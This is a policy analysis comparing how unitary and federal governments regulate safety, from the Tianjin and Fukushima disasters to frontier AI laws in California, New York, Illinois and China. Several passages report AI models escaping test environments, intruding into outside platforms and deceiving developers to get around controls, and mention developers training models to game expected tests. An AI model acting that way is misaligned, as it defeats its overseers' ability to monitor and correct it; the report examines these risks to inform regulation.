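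Within a week of the explosions, the Communist Party's disciplinary body announced an investigation into the head of the national work-safety agency, a former vice-mayor of Tianjin. The central government also ordered inspections of chemical storage sites across the country. In November 2016 courts convicted 49 people, including 25 officials, and gave Ruihai's chairman a suspended death sentence.

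These punishments did not prevent a similar disaster in March 2019, when an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, in Jiangsu province, killed 78 people. The national work-safety agency had published a list of 13 hazards at the plant about a year earlier. The central government had found the hazards and had the legal power to act, but nobody made sure that the plant fixed them.

### Fukushima and a regulator inside the industry ministry

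Japan is a unitary state, and before 2011 its central government held almost all the legal powers over nuclear safety. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but one of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

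In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency did not make TEPCO act on this. It also failed to pass on precautions that the United States had introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

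TEPCO withheld information too. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, but the company did not tell the agency until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

Employees had little reason to report problems to the regulator. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric, a TEPCO contractor, told the ministry that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Officials gave the inspector's name to TEPCO, and the falsification became public only two years later.

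Japan had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, to check the agency's work, but neither body was an independent check on the industry. The commission had few staff and could not give TEPCO orders. When it considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the power companies to write the explanation of why they did not need to.

A federal constitution would not necessarily have provided one. In the United States, a single federal agency regulates the radiation safety of reactors, and the states may not set their own rules. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress dealt with that conflict of interest in 1974 by abolishing the commission and creating a separate regulator.

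The local government acted first in the Fukushima accident. At 8.50 p.m. the prefecture told people within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave, and 33 minutes later the national government ordered an evacuation within 3 kilometres. Only about a fifth of the residents of the town next to the plant knew about the accident by then.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry, and restricted the new authority's staff from moving to offices that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Like South Korea after MERS, Japan changed its laws after a disaster but remained a unitary state.

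Prefectures also have more influence than the law gives them. By custom, power companies ask for the governor's agreement before they restart a reactor. In December 2017 the authority approved the safety of two reactors at TEPCO's largest plant, in Niigata, but the governor did not agree to a restart until November 2025. Part of the delay came from security failures, for which the authority barred the plant from operating for more than two years. Still, the custom shows that a region of a unitary state can have a veto in practice, at least while the central government and the companies choose to respect it.

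### Two sets of inspectors on American building sites

In the United States, federal and state workplace inspectors can be compared because they enforce nearly the same rules. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state can run its own workplace inspections or leave them to the federal government. The federal government pays up to half the cost of a state's programme, which must be "at least as effective" as the federal one. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, federal inspectors are responsible for private workplaces in 29 states.

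*Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* (Morantz, 2009) compared construction companies under the two systems in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The raw figures do not all favour the same system.

| Measure | Federal inspectors | State inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a large company had an inspection in a year | 35% | 42% |
| Serious violations found per inspection | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Fine collected per worker per inspection | $71 | $20 |
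| Injuries causing lost work, per 100,000 hours | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers | 17.9 | 15.1 |

State inspectors visited more often but found fewer serious violations and collected smaller fines. This could mean that the sites they visited were safer, so Morantz compared inspections that had found the same number of violations at companies with similar records. State inspectors were still less likely to collect a fine, and the fines they collected were 24% to 30% smaller.

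After adjusting for the type of work and other differences, Morantz estimated that injuries causing lost work were about 7% to 15% more common under state inspectors than under federal ones. Deaths, excluding vehicle accidents, were 14% to 18% less common. The difference in injuries came from smaller companies, with no clear difference among those with at least 40 employees.

Morantz offers two explanations for these opposite results. Companies under federal inspection may have hidden more injuries because they feared fines and extra attention. Deaths are much harder to hide, so in that case they would be the better guide, and state inspection would look safer. Or each system may prevent different accidents. State inspectors returned to the same companies far more often, which may prevent the rare failures that kill people, while heavier federal fines may prevent more of the common injuries.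 States chose their own systems, so other differences between them might have affected both results, but Morantz interviewed state officials and found no sign that injury rates had influenced their states' choices.

States where inspectors fined building sites less had fewer construction deaths, which complicates the lesson from banking, where states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures.

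Federal inspectors can also take over when a state fails to enforce workplace safety rules. In 1991 a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers, many of them trapped by locked doors. State inspectors had never visited the plant in its 11 years of operation. The federal government then enforced safety rules alongside the state, and formally gave up this role in 1995.

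The federal government may also become the weaker enforcer. *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again* (Khafagy, 2026) describes a report by Good Jobs First, a research group that promotes corporate accountability. The report found a significant drop in federal enforcement of wage and workplace-safety rules under the second Trump administration. States with their own inspectors can continue as before, but the 29 states that rely on federal inspectors for private workplaces have no inspectors ready to fill the gap.

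### What AI regulators could measure

China's air monitors suggest that an AI regulator could receive automatic records of security breaches and companies' use of computing power, in addition to testing models itself. Company staff would still maintain the systems that produce the records, as city officials once maintained the air monitors. A developer could also train a model to do well on tests it expected.

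Regulators would therefore need evidence that developers cannot influence, like the satellite data on air pollution. They can estimate a company's computing power from its electricity use and chip purchases, but they cannot learn from these what its unreleased models can do.

Private evaluators would not remove the problem. China's ministry paid its monitoring companies directly, but they still wanted other business from the cities they monitored. A government could bar AI evaluators from selling other services to the developers they test. Fisman and colleagues suspect that a similar ban in China might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work, and qualified AI evaluators are already scarce.

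The death ceilings show the risk of judging officials or companies by the number of incidents they report. A reporting threshold based on deaths or damage would also give developers a reason to estimate harm at just below the threshold. A rise in reports can result from better reporting. China's reported pollution rose by 35% when measurements became more accurate, and AI incident reports might similarly rise after a new law took effect. Officials who expected the public to blame them for the increase would be tempted to discourage reports.

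A regulator's place within government also matters. Several governments have placed their AI testing bodies in ministries that also promote the technology industry. Before 2011, Japan similarly housed its nuclear safety regulator in the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Serious AI incidents are also too rare for the kind of comparison Jia and Nie made between provinces. Each province had a death count for every year, and officials could hide only some of the deaths. Regulators could count minor AI incidents instead, but Morantz's results show that this could mislead them about serious risk. The states with more injuries had fewer deaths. Similarly, a developer with few minor incidents could still be the one most likely to cause a disaster.

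## The United States: state laws, federal testing and the dispute over pre-emption

US states have written most of the binding rules on frontier AI safety, while the federal government has most of the expertise needed to test models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal office tests many leading models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Congress has repeatedly debated overriding the state laws but has not yet done so.

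### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The act took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later changes count towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

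Monitoring under the act relies mainly on companies' own reports. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

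The last duty could give the state an early warning of a loss of control. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect or test a model.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, hides an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

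Because the framework is binding, each company decides much of what the state can enforce against it. If a company promises to delay a release until it has fixed a dangerous flaw, the state can sue if the company releases the model anyway. If the company promises only to consider the flaw, the state has little to enforce. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

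SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees who report danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

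These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that industry critics had sought.

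### Which incidents a state hears about

SB 53 requires a report on four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

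A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

This is a high reporting threshold. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. A cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million without injuring anyone would probably not count either. Only the fourth category, which covers deception, requires no harm, and the developer would have to notice the deception first. In 2026 California decided that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not reportable. *California’s first AI safety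 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes this gap.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force rather than the office. The office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to.

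### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition of changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful.

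Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), of the GW Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three laws were deliberately coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
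| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
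| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The shorter deadlines improve incident response less than they appear to, because New York and Illinois kept essentially the same definition of an incident. Neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline applies to an event below that definition's threshold.

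New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, can write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Large developers must also register with the New York department, name their main owners and share the cost of the programme (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The Office of Thrift Supervision had a reason to be lenient because it collected fees from savings banks that could choose another supervisor. AI developers cannot escape New York's rules that way, because the law covers any frontier model that operates in the state.

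Illinois added an outside audit requirement, which California and New York had considered and dropped. CSIS notes that early versions of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and that California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. A developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days, but it may make auditors work on its premises and restrict what they write down.

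These audits check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. They would still give the state its first evidence from someone other than the developer. The Center for American Entrepreneurship, which lobbies for start-ups, objects in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that nobody can yet audit frontier developers reliably. Illinois gave companies until 2028, which may be long enough for auditors to appear if the requirement creates demand for them.

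### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, came out in November 2026, a little over a year after Newsom signed the act. It argues that the law was meant to produce evidence, because governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may act too late. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials information to check them.

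The risks became less hypothetical that year. The writers point out that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They think California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They also want a stronger system of outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over developing better AI systems.

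There is little public evidence so far on whether companies comply. California's Office of Emergency Services is not required to produce its first summary of incidents until January 2027, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the state has received, if any.

States and the companies they regulate are recruiting from the same small pool of people who can do this work. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. A member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

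### Federal testing without a federal duty

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. According to CSIS, it has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its staff look for capabilities that threaten national security, such as skill at cyberattacks.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring developers to prove that such models were safe before releasing them. But the executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June set up only a voluntary scheme, in which companies can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The order does not let the government block a release if the tests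 go badly.

Even so, CAISI produces its own evidence about unreleased models, while state offices rely on documents from the company. In the terms of Sah and Stiglitz's model, CAISI is an independent reviewer whose approval nobody needs. The states can impose penalties but cannot carry out the tests.

The federal government also has no duty to tell a state what CAISI has found. California may forward incident reports to Washington, but a state cannot compel a federal agency to share information in return. If CAISI discovered that a company's published risk assessment was false, the attorney general who could sue over it might never find out.

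Some of this work could not move to the states. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires evaluators who know which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. Some state police officers may hold security clearances, but states do not run weapons laboratories or foreign intelligence services. A state could not find out on its own that a foreign government had stolen a model's weights. The Constitution also bars states from making treaties, so only the federal government could negotiate binding limits on AI with China.

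CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology companies. Japan's economy ministry had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima, when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The conflict is milder at CAISI because it does not regulate anyone, but an unwelcome test result still has to pass through a department that wants the industry to grow.

### What the executive can do without Congress

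The president's powers go well beyond the voluntary scheme. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the federal government issued an export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It did this under existing law, and no state could have done the same.

The Defense Department also used its power as a customer. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence systems.

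Courts have disagreed over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

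The case shows that the federal government can put heavy pressure on a developer within the United States, but it used that pressure against a company that wanted limits on the use of its model. The designation also has little force against a developer that does not need military business. Federal judges checked the executive, as Congress did during the bank rescue of 2008, so the separation of powers within the central government mattered more here than the division between Washington and the states.

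### Attempts to displace the state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and what followed.

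A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can pre-empt one. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a statement that federal law already displaces state AI laws where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. The group's position looks stronger than the states' position in 2004, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) exempted national banks from state mortgage laws. Congress had made the OCC the supervisor of national banks, but it has not given the commission that role for AI developers.

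No court had settled the question by the end of November. The main litigation concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law that relies mainly on notifying people. The state had already been reconsidering the act, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. But a state that expects an expensive lawsuit may back down even when it has a good legal case.

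The dispute over pre-emption returned to Congress on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but, unlike the 2025 ban, offered federal duties in exchange. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that it would have extended a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information until 2035.

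House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan also introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and their own purchasing standards. The bill is narrower than the executive's plans, but those three areas cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do.

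The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining over pre-emption by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill that would let stricter state laws survive. Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law therefore probably needs terms that both Democrats and the White House can accept.

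### The case for one federal rule

The best argument for pre-emption is that one state's legislators can in effect make policy for people in other states, who cannot vote for them. Developers release one model across the whole country, so the strictest large state can set the rules for everyone. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws have become a national standard in practice.

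A single regulator could also make better use of scarce experts. If every state hired its own evaluators, most would have only a handful of staff, and the best-qualified might work for none of them. A national office could combine company reports with classified intelligence, and it might keep secrets better. An incident report could describe a way to bypass a model's safeguards, and each state office that holds a copy is another target for hackers.

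The cost of complying with different state laws is a weaker argument for pre-empting laws on frontier models than for pre-empting those on other uses of AI. A developer can satisfy all three laws by writing one safety framework, reporting within 72 hours, hiring the auditor Illinois requires, protecting employees in all its offices and registering with the government offices that require it. Start-ups that train smaller models are exempt, and those that exceed the computing threshold but have less than $500 million in revenue avoid most of the requirements. States have introduced hundreds of other AI bills, on subjects from hiring to chatbots, and complying with fifty different sets of rules on those subjects could cost much more.

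### The case for keeping state laws

Supporters of state laws point first to the lack of a federal law. Before signing SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to the Daily Herald. A state law may be an improvement on having no law, even if an ideal federal law would be better.

Federal policy has also been easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. SB 53 passed later that year and remained in force while the White House opposed state regulation, providing the backup that Landau's theory predicts.

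The states are an incomplete backup, however, because regulators in California, New York and Illinois will all read the same frameworks and incident reports, written by the same companies. Illinois's audits should help, and so would state access to CAISI's results.

State experiments have begun to show which AI laws can pass, though not which prevent disasters. CSIS observes that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. From 2028, legislators elsewhere will be able to see what Illinois's audits cost and whether they find problems. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. People therefore disagree more sharply about pre-emption than about what the rules should require.

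Federal officials are better placed to test models and deal with foreign threats, but states can keep duties in force when a federal administration loses interest. Complete federal pre-emption is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds unless the new federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones and Congress makes them difficult to abandon.

### Possible compromises

Trahan's outline would make federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed, as Ding and colleagues recommended for mortgage lending. Deciding when a state law is more protective would be difficult. Suppose a federal law required reports within 72 hours but had no whistleblower protection. California's 15-day deadline would be weaker and its employee protections stronger. If a court compared each provision separately, California would lose its deadline and keep its employee protections. If it compared the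 laws as a whole, either could be judged more protective. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring provision-by-provision comparison.

A federal floor would also not satisfy companies that want a single rule, because a state could still set a much higher standard. Its main benefit to them would be a common minimum and perhaps a common reporting format.

The Great American AI Act draft relied instead on a time limit. Its pre-emption would have expired after three years, and states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted again. That is better for the states than permanent pre-emption, but three years is a long time in frontier AI. If such a bill became law in mid-2027, it could block state rules until mid-2030 and might delay Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, until after that. Pre-emption would be safer if it began only when the federal audits did.

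A third possibility is for federal law to displace a state duty only where a working federal duty replaces it. The state laws already contain a voluntary version of this arrangement. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then comply with the federal rule instead. A developer that does so and breaks the federal rule also violates California law, so the state can still sue if the federal government does not. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable outside audits.

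This arrangement removes duplicate paperwork but keeps the states as a second enforcer. If Congress doesn't want states to judge whether federal rules are good enough, it could give that decision to a court or a federal agency and still let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. This seems the most promising compromise for incident reporting, since a national office would receive every report and states would keep their power to act on them.

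### Could California shut down a model?

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later the state released its recommendations. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, the state should:

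- set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, using shutdown plans that companies have prepared and had verified
- be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement

The proposals address the main weaknesses of SB 53. A company could no longer limit its obligations by promising little, and the state would have evidence from outside the company. They also bring back the shutdown requirement that made SB 1047 so controversial, which had no longer seemed politically viable. CSIS, whose analysis ran to June 2026, found the requirement in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Since then, according to the governor's office, models have escaped test environments and attacked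 outside platforms in dozens of incidents.

The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor may have other priorities. Two related laws already exist. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

California has a better chance of enforcing a shutdown order than any other state, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters and many of their staff there. A court could order their managers to switch off a model even if the servers were in Texas. A company could leave the state to escape the law, but not during an emergency. The order would not stop people from using a model whose weights the company had already published.

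A shutdown in California could also cut off users in every other state, and companies would probably argue that California was regulating commerce beyond its borders. The Supreme Court was fairly tolerant of such effects in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the pork came from other states. But that law applied to sales within California, and an order to stop serving a model in Ohio would go further. California would have a stronger legal case if it ordered a company to stop running a dangerous model from within the state or selling it to Californians. A company might then find it simpler to withdraw the model everywhere.

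California would find it harder to restrict federal uses. SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the military relied on the model, the federal government could go to court to keep the model running and would probably win. California might then be able to stop a company from serving hospitals and banks but not the Defense Department.

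An emergency order would also need good evidence within hours. California has no laboratory like CAISI, so it would depend on the developer, its independent evaluators or a tip from federal officials. Companies would almost certainly challenge an order, and a judge who saw only a vague warning might suspend it the next day. The legislature could reduce this risk by defining in advance which events justify a shutdown, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and by requiring companies to keep the logs needed to prove that such an event occurred.

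A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to enforce than a shutdown. Officials can check from outside whether a public model is still answering users, but not how much of a company's research its own models are doing. The company could also move some of that work to an office in another state. A state cap would regulate AI development directly, and the draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws of that kind.

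## China: central rules, local offices and emergency powers

In China, unlike in the United States, central bodies write nearly all the binding rules on AI, and provincial offices apply them. The country still has no general AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). It relies on cybersecurity law, regulations for particular kinds of AI service, and technical standards. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

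### Who sets policy and who carries it out

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen party leaders, sets the direction of policy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping, who also leads the party, called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns such instructions into plans and regulations.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes most of the detailed rules for AI services. It is a government regulator and also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, so its officials work for both the party and the state. It guides the standards committee TC260. Companies and research institutes helped the committee write its newest safety framework, according to the state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

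Other central bodies with a say include the planning agency, the army, and the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and the police, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Asia Society finds that in both China and the United States, the officials who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models.

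Every province has a cyberspace office, which takes applications from AI companies and receives reports of incidents. It follows the CAC's rules, but the province's party committee has the most influence over the careers of the office's leaders. Cities have cyberspace offices too, though their governments put more effort into attracting AI companies than into regulating them.

### Registering a model

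Rules that the CAC issued in 2023 require a security assessment and registration for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots in China.

The company first assesses itself. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe the process, set out in the national standard of April 2025, in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The company must have documents showing that its training data were lawful, that the people who labelled the data followed the rules, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service after release. It must then test the model for 31 kinds of risk.

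TC260's 2024 version of these requirements set exact pass marks. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of harmless ones.

The company then applies to the provincial cyberspace office, in this case Zhejiang's. That office checks the documents and can test the model with its own questions, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of the officials' questions concerned political topics and Xi. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. The CAC publishes their names but not their test results.

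### What the tests cover

Most of the 31 risks concern what the model might say. Eight are kinds of banned content, such as calls to overthrow the government, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers. None covers a model helping someone make a pathogen or deceiving its developers. A February 2024 draft told companies to watch for long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for these capabilities to the registration process, but regulators have not yet required them.

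The existing pass marks would be too low for such tests. A censor might accept a chatbot that handles nine out of ten political questions well. But if a model refused nine out of ten requests for help with a pathogen, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

Registration also comes too late to catch some dangers. The 2023 rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months without registering it. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from such internal use to the state.

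Some Chinese institutions do test for dangerous capabilities, but outside the registration process. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that reaches a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line can face limits on its development or release. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported tests of 15 coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and rated two as high risk. One measure was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code.

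More such testing followed in 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a new state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform in July and found that several models had crossed a key threshold. The newsletter also reported that a major state-backed testing body had added frontier risks to its own benchmark earlier in the year. Like CAISI in the United States, these testers can find a danger but cannot block a model's release.

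Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. A July 2025 revision put more weight on misuse of frontier AI, but DeepSeek did not join that round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies and 17 others promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, none of the Chinese companies had done so, and neither had five of the others.

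### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since 2024. TC260's first AI safety framework, published that September, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a warning about a possible sudden leap in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control one of its principles, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes.

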